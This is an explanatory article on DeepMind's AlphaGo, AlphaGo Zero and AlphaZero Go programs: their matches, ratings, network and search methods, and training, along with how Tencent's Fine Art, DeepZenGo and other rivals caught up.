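# AlphaGo, AlphaZero and the time rivals took to match superhuman Go play

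## What did DeepMind's Go programs achieve from 2015 to 2017?

AlphaGo is a family of computer programs that play the board game Go. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google acquired in 2014, built the first version, which beat a professional player five games to none in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a head start. Later versions defeated the best players in the world, and by the end of 2017 DeepMind had an even stronger program that had learned Go without studying human games. DeepMind published papers on how the programs worked but kept the code and the weights private. The weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and even complete code plays badly without them, so anyone else who wanted a program that strong had to build and train one.

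### The game, its ranks and its ratings

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player who fills the last empty point next to a group of enemy stones captures the group. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White gets compensation points called komi. In AlphaGo's first match, komi was 7.5 points, with the half point preventing a tie. Go began in China more than 25 centuries ago and has tens of millions of players in East Asia, according to The Christian Science Monitor's 2017 news report *Computer beats Chinese champion in game of Go*.

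A beginner starts at around 30 kyu, works down to 1 kyu, and then climbs through the amateur dan ranks to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan. The weaker player can place handicap stones on the board before play starts, and the number needed for an even contest roughly measures the gap in strength. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a page that charts programs' results against humans since 1989, counts one amateur rank as one stone and one professional rank as a third of a stone. By that count, the professional scale covers less than three stones.

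Programs play each other far more often than they play ranked humans, so researchers usually compare them by Elo rating. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player who leads by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games, or about 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, which introduced AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) equated 230 points with roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS, an online Go server.

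### Why the methods that worked in chess failed in Go

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs of that kind search possible moves to a certain depth, then score the positions they reach with a formula that experts wrote by hand, using factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king.

Both parts of this were harder in Go. Silver and colleagues gave typical figures of 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, against 250 and 150 for Go, or roughly 10^123 possible sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. Size alone can't explain the difficulty, because chess is also far too large to search to the end. The worse problem was the scoring formula. A Go stone's value depends on whether the stones around it will live or die many moves later, and nobody managed to write a formula that judged this well. Without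 one, searching deeper helped little. Between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors kept improving chess programs but had little effect on Go programs.

Monte Carlo tree search ("tree search" from here on) got around this problem in 2006. In its early form, a program judged a position by playing many fast, partly random games from there to the end and averaging the results. It played most of these games from the moves that had done best so far. Go programs then improved steadily with faster hardware. By 2015 the leading commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on KGS, and the strongest open-source program, Pachi, had reached 2 dan.

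In 2013 and 2014, the Go program Crazy Stone played at a strong amateur level, well below a professional's. In 2013 it beat Yoshio Ishida, a 9-dan professional, with four handicap stones, according to Wikipedia's article *Computer Go*. The next year it played a best-of-five match without a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. It won the first game by a point and a half but lost the match.

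### Fan Hui, October 2015

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the rest by resignation. Fan Hui won two of five informal games with less thinking time, but the two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

DeepMind kept the result quiet until its paper appeared in *Nature* on 28 January 2016. Aja Huang, one of the two lead authors, told the computer-go mailing list that the paper and all the games were available online. The paper described the stages of training, the search and many of the settings, but came without code or weights.

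In that paper's tournament, played at five seconds per move, AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi and two weaker programs. It won 77% of its games when it gave Crazy Stone four handicap stones (White kept the komi, which made the handicap slightly smaller than usual). The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, or GPUs. It had a rating of 3,140, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone. That gap equals about five amateur ranks, and Crazy Stone would be expected to win about one game in a thousand.

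Better ideas account for only part of this gap. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) pointed out that DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, more than any earlier Go program that he knew of, and used far more hardware. He estimated from DeepMind's scaling tests that AlphaGo with a single GPU rated about 2,200, only a little above Crazy Stone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGo, which had two seconds per move in those tests while Crazy Stone had five in the tournament, but resources still explain part of the gap.

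Brundage also found that rivals were already taking a similar approach. One or two researchers at Facebook had built darkforest, a program that combined neural networks with tree search and reached 5 dan on KGS. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly helped by neural networks, had briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Some experts had expected a program to need another decade to beat a professional. Others had come much closer, including Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in about four years.

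### Lee Sedol, March 2016

In Seoul on 9–15 March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles and was a much stronger opponent than Fan Hui. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

This was a different program from the one in the January paper. DeepMind later named the earlier version AlphaGo Fan and the newer one AlphaGo Lee, and rated them at 3,144 and 3,739. With a gap of 595 points, the newer version should win about 97% of games against the older one. DeepMind released the match games with Fan Hui's commentary, and three games that AlphaGo had played against itself, but no paper on what had changed. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues first described the changes 19 months later, in a single paragraph in the methods section of *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a paper about another program. AlphaGo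 Lee had larger networks, trained for longer and learned to judge positions from a different source of games.

### The Master games and Ke Jie, December 2016 to May 2017

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Magist began beating professionals on Tygem, an online Go server. It soon changed its name to Master and moved to a second server, FoxGo. By 4 January it had played 60 fast games. *AlphaGo*, a catalogue of the program's public games on a website of the Dutch research institute CWI, lists all 60 as wins, including three against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and five against Park Junghwan of South Korea. Some of the opponents' identities are guesses from their account names. Scientific American noted one possible exception to the streak at the time, but DeepMind also counts 60 wins and no losses. After the games, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, confirmed that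 the player was a "new prototype version" of AlphaGo being tested unofficially, as quoted in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017).

Outsiders could replay the games, but they had no description of the program until October 2017, almost ten months after Master first appeared. Until then, rivals who wanted to match the strongest version of AlphaGo had to work from a paper about AlphaGo Fan, which DeepMind later rated about 1,700 points below Master.

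AlphaGo won all three games of an official match against Ke Jie, then 19, in Wuzhen, China, on 23–27 May 2017. It won the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Between the second and third games, it also beat a team of five leading Chinese professionals who chose their moves together.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition on the last day of the event. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself and promised one more paper on the improvements since 2016. They hoped that "other developers will pick up the baton" and build strong programs of their own.

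It is unclear which of these matches marks the start of superhuman play. DeepMind's researchers described AlphaGo as the first superhuman Go program because it beat Lee Sedol. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, preferred 2017. She noted that beating Ke Jie did not by itself prove AlphaGo the better player, but that a newer version beat the May 2017 version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the newer one would be at least his equal. The two dates are 14 months apart, so the choice between them changes any measurement of how long rivals took to catch up by that amount.

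### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, October 2017 to December 2018

The promised paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 October 2017 and introduced AlphaGo Zero. This program started from random play, whereas the earlier versions had started by imitating human games. It produced all of its training data by playing against itself (self-play). After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, over 29 million games, and this version beat Master by 89 games to 11.

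Silver and colleagues compared the versions in an internal tournament at five seconds per move. The table gives their ratings and also includes AlphaZero, which was not in the tournament. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Version | Main result | Elo | Chips used in play | First paper to describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | January 2016 |
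| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | October 2017 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online, December 2016 to January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | October 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 89–11 against Master | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | October 2017 |
| AlphaZero | 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | – | 4 TPUs | December 2017 |

AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master implies a win rate of 87%, close to the 89% in their direct match, so the two ratings are consistent. But the ratings compare only programs, most of them DeepMind's own, and AlphaGo Zero played no human in these tests, so we can only guess what human rank its 5,185 points would correspond to. The programs also came to use less hardware. Master and AlphaGo Zero each played on one machine with four chips, so raw computing power during the game no longer explained their strength.

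The same paper finally described Master, in a few lines. Master used almost the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but its training started from human games and it kept some handcrafted inputs. DeepMind released 83 game records with the paper, including 20 from each of the two matches.

AlphaZero followed in December 2017 in a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied one method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In Go, AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, remained the strongest Go program DeepMind had described, because DeepMind did not repeat that run with AlphaZero.

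*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, came out in *Science* a year later, on 7 December 2018. It reported a win rate of 61% in Go, which corresponds to a lead of about 78 Elo points. Some other figures changed more from the preprint. AlphaZero passed the level of AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours of training in the preprint and after 30 hours in the journal article, which also listed fewer chips for training the network. The article's statement on available materials lists further game records and pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that people can read but computers cannot run, but no working code or weights. The authors also disclosed three patent applications related to the work.

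An outside group therefore had a published method and a few hundred games to study, but had to write the program and pay for the training itself. It also could not play AlphaGo to find out whether it had caught up. So the time between a DeepMind result and the first rival program to match it (the lag) depends on which result it is measured from and what evidence counts as a match. How long did rivals take, and was the delay mainly due to the cost of self-play, details that DeepMind left out of its papers, or how few groups were trying?

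## How do AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero work?

All of DeepMind's Go programs choose moves in the same basic way. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being good, a value network estimates who will win from a position, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The policy network narrows the search to a few of the 250 or so legal moves, and the value network lets the search stop long before the end of the game. The programs differ mainly in the source of their training data. The 2016 AlphaGo learned first from human games, while AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned only from games against themselves.

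### The networks in the 2016 AlphaGo

A neural network is a calculation controlled by numbers called weights. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples and changes the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. AlphaGo's networks were convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same small pattern detectors to every part of the board. This design had worked very well for recognizing images. The input was a stack of 48 grids, each 19 by 19. The grids showed where the stones were, how recently the players had placed them, how many empty points were next to each group, and a few other facts. Two grids marked moves that would capture stones in a ladder or escape from one. A ladder is a forced chase that can run across the whole board.

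DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict strong human players' moves, using 28.4 million positions from games by 6-dan to 9-dan players on the Go server KGS. On positions held back from training, the most accurate version predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result from another group.

The more accurate version of the network was also slower. It averaged its outputs over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without any search, it won 69% of its games against the smaller network that AlphaGo used in matches. When Silver and colleagues used it in AlphaGo's search, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long.

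In the second stage, the policy network improved by self-play. It started as a copy of the human-trained network and played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against the open-source program Pachi.

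The third stage produced the value network, which takes a position and outputs a single number for the expected result. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but the network memorized them because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then created 30 million positions, each from a separate game. In each game, the human-trained network played the opening, a single random move added variety, and the improved network played both sides to the end. Training on these positions gave an error of 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions, so the network was no longer memorizing.

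AlphaGo also had a much simpler policy for rollouts, the fast games it played to the end to judge a position. This policy used only small local patterns and chose the human's move 24% of the time, but it took just 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network.

### How the search combined them

The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the position on the board. For every move in the tree, it stores the policy network's probability (P), the number of playouts that have passed through the move (its visits), and the average result of those playouts (Q). In the 2016 AlphaGo, each playout had four steps:

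1. The search started at the current position and followed the most promising move at each turn, according to the PUCT formula below, until it reached the edge of the tree.
2. If about 40 playouts had already reached the position there, the search added it to the tree, and the policy network gave each of its legal moves a probability.
3. The search judged the position in two ways, with the value network and with one rollout to the end of the game. It gave the two results equal weight.
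4. The search updated the average and the visit count of every move along the path.

When its search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest average evaluation is riskier, because a move with few playouts can have a high average by luck.

The search worked better with the original policy network, trained on human games, than with the version improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested this was because humans spread their choices over several promising moves, while self-play had trained the improved network to concentrate on a single best one. The improved network therefore chose no moves in the finished program, but it produced the games used to train the value network.

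DeepMind also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes components to measure how much each contributes. All the versions below ran on one machine with five seconds per move. In the versions without a policy network, a simpler pattern-based policy supplied the move probabilities.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | 2,177 |
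| No policy network | 2,077 |
| Value network only, with search | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Rollouts only, with search | 1,457 |

Removing any one of the three parts lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 to 813 points. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, so AlphaGo would still have been the strongest program in the tournament with any one part missing. The value network was the newest idea of the three, yet removing it lowered the rating less than removing rollouts did.

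For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind improved the value network by training it on fast games played by the complete program, including the search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this several times, using each improved value network to produce better games for training the next one. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes this as a first step towards its own method.

### How the search chooses which move to explore

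At every turn inside a playout, the search must decide between moves that have done well so far and moves that it has hardly tried. PUCT gives each move a score, and the search follows the move with the highest one:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Q is the move's average result so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large when the policy network gave the move a high probability and shrinks as the move is visited more. "Total visits" counts the visits to all the moves available in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

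Suppose that a position has had 100 visits, and that Q is the share of playouts won. Move A has won 55% of the time, has a probability of 0.5 and has had 60 visits. Move B has won 50% of the time, has a probability of 0.1 and has had 5 visits. Other moves account for the remaining 35 visits. The square root of 100 is 10, so with c = 1.5 the scores are:

- Move A: 0.55 + 1.5 × 0.5 × 10 / 61 = 0.67
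- Move B: 0.50 + 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.75

The search explores B, although A has the higher average and probability. With c = 0.5, the bonuses are a third as large, so A scores 0.591 and B scores 0.583, and the search explores A instead.

The search keeps preferring B only if B turns out to be good. If c is 1.5 and B's average stays at 0.50, B receives three more playouts, and then A has the higher score again. If those playouts go well, B's average rises and the search keeps returning to B. Over a long search the bonuses shrink, and the averages determine which move the search picks.

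If c is too low, the program can miss a strong move that looks poor at first, and if c is too high, it wastes playouts on bad moves. The best value also depends on how the program scores results. DeepMind's programs scored a loss as −1 and a win as 1, a range twice as wide as the 0-to-1 scale in this example, so c would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. The 2016 paper gave c as 5, but the AlphaGo Zero paper did not give a value.

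### One network with two outputs

AlphaGo Zero replaced the policy and value networks with a single network that has two outputs. One output gives a probability for playing at each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The other gives a value between −1 and 1 for the player whose turn it is. A value of 0.2 means that player wins about 60% of the time.

DeepMind also removed the handcrafted inputs. The new network received 17 grids, which showed each player's stones in the last eight positions and which color was to move. It needed the earlier positions because the rules of Go forbid some repetitions, and it needed the color because White receives komi.

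The network was residual, a design that had recently become standard in image recognition. It was a stack of blocks, each with two convolutional layers. Each block adds its input to the output of its layers, so the layers only have to learn a correction to that input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. AlphaGo Lee's networks had 12 convolutional layers, whereas the 20-block AlphaGo Zero had 39 in the main part of its network and the 40-block version had 79.

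Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million games played by AlphaGo Zero to separate the effect of this design from that of the new training method. The networks were either residual or of the older type, and either separate or combined. When used with AlphaGo Zero's search, the residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about another 600. Combining them saved computation, but they thought it helped mainly because a network doing both jobs learns more general features of the position. A large part of AlphaGo Zero's advantage therefore came from a network design that other groups could copy from the paper.

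AlphaGo Zero's search was simpler than AlphaGo's. It used no rollouts and evaluated each new position using only the network's value estimate. Every playout added its final position to the tree, without waiting for that position to be visited 40 times. In training games, the program ran 1,600 playouts for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and had no human games to imitate, so it learned good moves from its own search. The search looked ahead, so it usually found a better move than the network's first guess. DeepMind trained the network to choose the search's move without looking ahead. The network's better guesses then helped the next search find even better moves, and the program repeated this cycle throughout training.

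The network never fully replaced the search. At the end of the 40-day run, the network playing alone, with no lookahead, had a rating of 3,055. That was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan with its full search, but 2,130 points below the same network with search.

This kind of training gives the network much more information than the result of the game does. In the 2016 self-play stage, every move by the winner counted as good and every move by the loser as bad, even though winners also make mistakes. In *Eric Jang*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo on a sabbatical, the host points out that the search avoids this problem by providing a better move at every turn.

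For every position in a self-play game, the program saved three things. These were the position itself, the share of playouts that the search had given to each move (π), and the eventual winner (z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise). The network's own outputs for the position are its move probabilities (p) and its value (v). Training changed the weights (θ) to reduce this loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is:

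loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. If the player to move wins, the term is 0.16 when the network's value was 0.6 and 2.56 when it was −0.6, so the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities with the search's. The symbol Σ means adding up π × log p over all the moves. Suppose the search gave 80% of its playouts to one move and 20% to another, and the network gave each a probability of 50%. The term is then 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.50 when the network's probabilities are also 80% and 20%.

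The third term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a constant, k, which DeepMind set to 0.0001. This term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorizing its examples.

The first two terms counted equally in self-play training. When DeepMind trained the same network on human games for comparison, it multiplied the first term by 0.01, because with so few games the network might have memorized the results again.

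### The training loop and the 55% test

Three processes ran at the same time. One played games, one trained the network on recent games, and one tested whether the newly trained network was better than the current best.

The current best network played both sides of every training game, in rounds of 25,000 games. For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose moves at random in proportion to the search's visits, so that the games varied enough to learn from. A move with 20% of the visits had a 20% chance of being played. At the start of each search, the program also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities, with a weight of one quarter, so the search sometimes tried moves that the network had rated as unlikely. To save time, the program resigned games that looked lost, but it played a tenth of the games to the end to check that it was not resigning too early. It adjusted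 the resignation threshold to keep wrong resignations below 5%.

The training process sampled batches of 2,048 positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games. It saved a new version of the network after every 1,000 batches. The testing process then played 400 games between that version and the current best. The new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of them.

This rule was meant to avoid promoting a network that had only been lucky. If two networks are equally strong, the new one will win more than 220 of 400 games only about 2% of the time. But the test could also reject real improvements. A network that was 35 Elo points stronger would win 55% of its games on average, so it would pass only about half the time. Training continued from the latest network even when it failed the test, and the old network kept producing the games until a later version passed.

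"Zero training" means that AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but it still had some knowledge of Go. DeepMind gave it the rules, a way to score finished games, and a network shaped like the board. The program also used the fact that the rules of Go work the same way when the board is rotated or reflected. This turned every training position into eight, and the search gave the network one of the eight versions at random each time. But DeepMind dropped a rule from all earlier programs that stopped a player from filling in the empty points that keep its own stones alive.

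### What the two AlphaGo Zero runs achieved

The three-day run trained a 20-block network, which beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The 40-day run started again from random weights with a 40-block network, which beat Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues published games from several stages of the shorter run. After 3 hours, the program focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, it had learned the basics of which groups live or die and how to build territory. After 36 hours, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. It learned ladders surprisingly late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

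DeepMind also compared the shorter run with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. At the end of the run, the human-trained network was still better at predicting professionals' moves (54% correct, compared with 49%), but the self-play network was better at predicting who would win their games. The self-play network had learned to play well, but somewhat differently from humans.

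Repeating this work would have taken anyone else longer than three days. DeepMind had tuned the search settings with an automatic method, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again for the 40-day run using the network from the three-day run. A rival with only the paper would have to find good settings itself, and each attempt required many games.

### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero used the same network design and loss as AlphaGo Zero, but DeepMind removed several parts so that one program could also learn chess and shogi.

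The biggest change was to drop the 55% test. AlphaZero continually updated a single network and always used the latest version to generate the next games. This saved the computation spent on test games and let small improvements affect the training data immediately, but a bad update could affect it just as quickly. AlphaZero also ran 800 playouts per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero, which reduced the computation per game but made the search shallower.

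AlphaZero did not use rotations and reflections of the board, because they would change the meaning of a position in chess or shogi. Its network predicted the average result, which allowed for draws, while AlphaGo Zero's had predicted only wins and losses. DeepMind did not tune the search separately for each game. The only game-specific settings were the amount of random noise and, in the journal version of the paper, the learning-rate schedule.

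The table compares the AlphaGo Zero runs with the Go run in the AlphaZero preprint.

| Run | Time | Self-play games | Training batches | Playouts per move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 3 days | 4.9 million | 700,000 of 2,048 positions | 1,600 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 40 days | 29 million | 3.1 million of 2,048 positions | 1,600 | 89–11 against Master |
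| AlphaZero, preprint | 34 hours | 21 million | 700,000 of 4,096 positions | 800 | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks |

AlphaZero trained on batches twice as large as its opponent's and on about four times as many games, so its win does not prove that the changes made the method better. In the journal version, Silver and colleagues drew the more modest conclusion that a general method could match one that had used the symmetry of the board to get eight times as much data. The result meant that someone rebuilding the program could leave out the test and the symmetry, at least with enough games.

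The journal article describes a slower run than the preprint does, with the same number of batches taking 13 days. In this run, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 74,000 batches, compared with 165,000 in the preprint. Both runs used 5,000 TPUs to play the games, so the slower one probably produced many more new games per batch. The article also reports that independent runs reached similar strength, which suggests that AlphaZero's success did not depend on a lucky start.

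### What a rival had to rebuild

In the 2026 interview, Jang said that a few thousand dollars of rented computing could now do what had once taken DeepMind a whole research team and millions of dollars, and gave much of the credit to AI models that write code. In October 2017, a rival had to build five things, mostly from scratch:

- The network. The AlphaGo Zero paper listed every layer and its size, and free software for building such networks already existed. This was the easiest part to copy.
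- The search. The basic steps fit on a page, but a fast version is harder to write. A graphics processor works efficiently only when it evaluates several positions at once, and AlphaGo Zero evaluated them in groups of eight. To collect a group, the program ran several playouts in parallel and temporarily counted each unfinished one as a loss, which steered the others towards different moves.
- The self-play system. Many machines had to play games continuously, send in the results and receive new weights. They also had to apply the rules without mistakes. Two human players can agree that a group of stones is dead and stop, but the scoring rules that AlphaGo Zero used in training count any stone still on the board as alive. Dwarkesh Podcast's guest had recently found a bug in his own code in a case of this kind.
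- The training loop. This program chose positions from recent games, updated the network and, in AlphaGo Zero's version, ran the 400-game tests. The paper gave the batch size, the loss and the schedule for slowing the rate of learning as training went on.
- The data. Anyone could download human games from KGS, which was enough to train a policy network like the first one in the 2016 AlphaGo. But DeepMind did not release the millions of self-play games. The few hundred games that it did publish were far too few, and an ordinary game record shows only the moves, without the search's visit counts that the network needs for training. A rival therefore had to play millions of games of its own, and this took far more computing power than training the network on them.

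## How did Tencent's Fine Art and other closed programs catch up?

Between 2016 and 2018, at least three companies outside Google built Go programs that could beat top professionals. Like DeepMind, they kept their code and weights private. The Chinese internet company Tencent began considering the project that became Fine Art in January 2016, on the day DeepMind's first AlphaGo paper came out. About a year later, Fine Art was winning nine in ten online games against champions. Japan's DeepZenGo started from a much stronger program but improved more slowly. Golaxy, from a small company in Beijing, followed in 2018. Work on Fine Art and DeepZenGo began long before the AlphaGo Zero paper, so their developers had only the first paper to work from.

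### Fine Art's first year

On 28 January 2016, Yao Xing, a Tencent vice president, messaged an engineer, Liu Yongsheng, to ask whether he was confident he could build a Go program, and said they could start with chess if not. Liu knew little about computer Go and spent the Chinese New Year holiday reading about it. When Yao asked again on 17 February, Liu promised a demo within a month. Liu told this story in March 2017 to Synced, an AI news site, which also published the dates in this table.

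| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2016 | First demo, at about 5 kyu |
| End of March 2016 | Tencent makes the project official |
| End of June 2016 | Stronger than amateur 6 dan |
| 23 August 2016 | First win over a professional, under a pseudonym |
| 2 November 2016 | First win over a world champion, Jiang Weijie |
| 19 November 2016 | One win and one loss against Ke Jie |
| 28 November 2016 | Five wins and one loss against Park Junghwan |
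| From 14 February 2017 | Wins about 90% of games against national and world champions |
| 3 March 2017 | First player to reach 10 dan on Fox Go |
| 19 March 2017 | Wins the UEC Cup, a tournament for Go programs |

Fine Art climbed ten ranks, from 5 kyu to 6 dan, in under four months. Earlier programs had taken about nine years to cover the same distance. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) puts them generally below 6 kyu in 2006 and at up to about 6 dan in 2015. Tencent's team moved much faster because it had a published method and could download the human games the method needed. Going from strong amateur to beating champions nine times in ten took Fine Art twice as long as the first ten ranks.

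The table's games against people all took place on Fox Go, Tencent's online server. The 10-dan rank was new, and programs and people had to earn it against the server's strongest accounts. According to a timeline in *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, a forum thread started by Uberdude, Fine Art qualified by winning at least 18 of its last 20 games against top-rated 9-dan players. Ke Jie reached 10 dan later.

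Synced counted 406 wins for Fine Art in 534 games up to 9 March 2017, and China Daily's *Chinese AI wins computer Go tournament* (2017) gave 388 wins in 509 games up to the same date. Both come to 76%. This average understates how strong the program was by then, because it includes months of games by weaker versions. The improvement is clearer in its games against Ke Jie. China Daily reported that it won 16 of 21, and Quartz reported that the last ten games, all wins, came after an update in February. If both counts are right, Fine Art had won about six games and lost five before the update. A program with a 74% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in 20 tries, so the updated version's win rate against Ke Jie was probably higher than 74%.

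### What Tencent disclosed about the method

Thirteen people worked on Fine Art. Liu told Synced that about half of them developed the algorithm and the other half applied it. The overall design "more or less follows" the January 2016 paper, with a policy network, a value network and a tree search. The team trained Fine Art on human games and then on games it played against itself.

Liu said the main improvement was that the team had found ways to generate better self-play data, which made the value network more accurate. He cited capturing races as an example of the program's strength. In these races, two groups of stones surround each other and only the faster one survives. A value network can easily misjudge them, since one empty point may decide which group lives. Liu didn't explain how the new data differed from ordinary self-play games.

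Professional players also helped, though Liu said that no human rules went into the program. Once Fine Art was beating ordinary players every time, its developers could no longer judge how strong it was or where it went wrong. They hired Luo Xihe, a 9-dan professional, as its training partner, and strong players went through its games to find mistakes and their causes, which the team then tried to fix. Tencent could also measure its progress better than most rivals could, because many of the best players in the world already used Fox Go and would play an unknown account.

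Liu said that Fine Art had a single-site version and a version spread over many machines, that the two differed only slightly in strength, and that even the larger one used less hardware than DeepMind had published. DeepMind's published system was so large that Fine Art could still have used a great deal of hardware. Liu's comparison also covered only the machines that choose moves during a game. Tencent generated its training data on its own cloud service, and Liu gave no figure for that, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Fine Art took much computing power to train.

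Yao and Liu both promised to publish the technical details and data in academic papers, but these seem never to have appeared. A search of the main preprint server for AI research finds no paper on Fine Art, though it could miss one published only in Chinese. Whatever the team learned about generating self-play games therefore did little to help other groups.

Wu and colleagues, at National Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, provide better evidence of how much a rival could achieve by following the January 2016 paper. They repeated its training stages with small changes. Their first policy network predicted the human's move in 56% of positions from KGS, compared with 57% for AlphaGo's. After one round of self-play, their improved network won 70% of its games against Pachi, while AlphaGo's had won 85%. They then played 30 million self-play games to train a value network, the same number as DeepMind.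 These games took fairly little computation because the policy network chose every move without a search. By May 2017, a university group could repeat the whole 2016 method and come close to its published figures for the policy networks.

### DeepZenGo

On 1 March 2016, a week before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the Japanese video-sharing company Dwango launched the DeepZenGo project with the support of the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's Go association. According to *Zenに関するおすすめ記事*, a page on the Japanese engineering news site fabcross for エンジニア, the project was built around Yoji Ojima and Hideki Kato, the developers of Zen. They had years of experience, and Zen was already at 6 dan when Tencent's first demo was at 5 kyu. The Matsuo Lab at the University of Tokyo helped with development, and Dwango's research group, Dwango Media Village, trained the program on its own GPU cluster.

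DeepZenGo reached 9 dan on KGS in September 2016. Two months later it played three official games against Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, who won 2–1. The games had no handicap, and each player had two hours plus extra time, according to Nihon Ki-in's *The second Go Denou-sen match, Cho Chihun vs DeepZenGo* (2016). Cho was widely considered the best player in the world in the 1980s and still played at a top professional level in 2016, though he was no longer the best in Japan, according to the European Go Federation's *Cho Chikun 9p defeats AI DeepZen by 2-1*. The professional Michael Redmond thought the program played the opening and middle game of the first game at a professional level, then lost in the endgame, as reported in American Go E-Journal's *Cho defeats Deep Zen Go; Game 2 Tonight at 11* (2016).

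In March 2017 DeepZenGo played in a tournament against a leading player from each of South Korea, China and Japan. It lost to Mi Yuting and Park Junghwan and beat Iyama Yuta (*World Go Championship 2017*).

Wu and colleagues blamed komi for DeepZenGo's loss to Mi Yuting. Following AlphaGo, developers trained value networks for a komi of 7.5, but this game used 6.5. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, White wins by half a point with a komi of 7.5 but loses by half a point with 6.5. DeepZenGo played White, so its value network could evaluate a lost position as won. Developers had accepted this risk because few games are so close.

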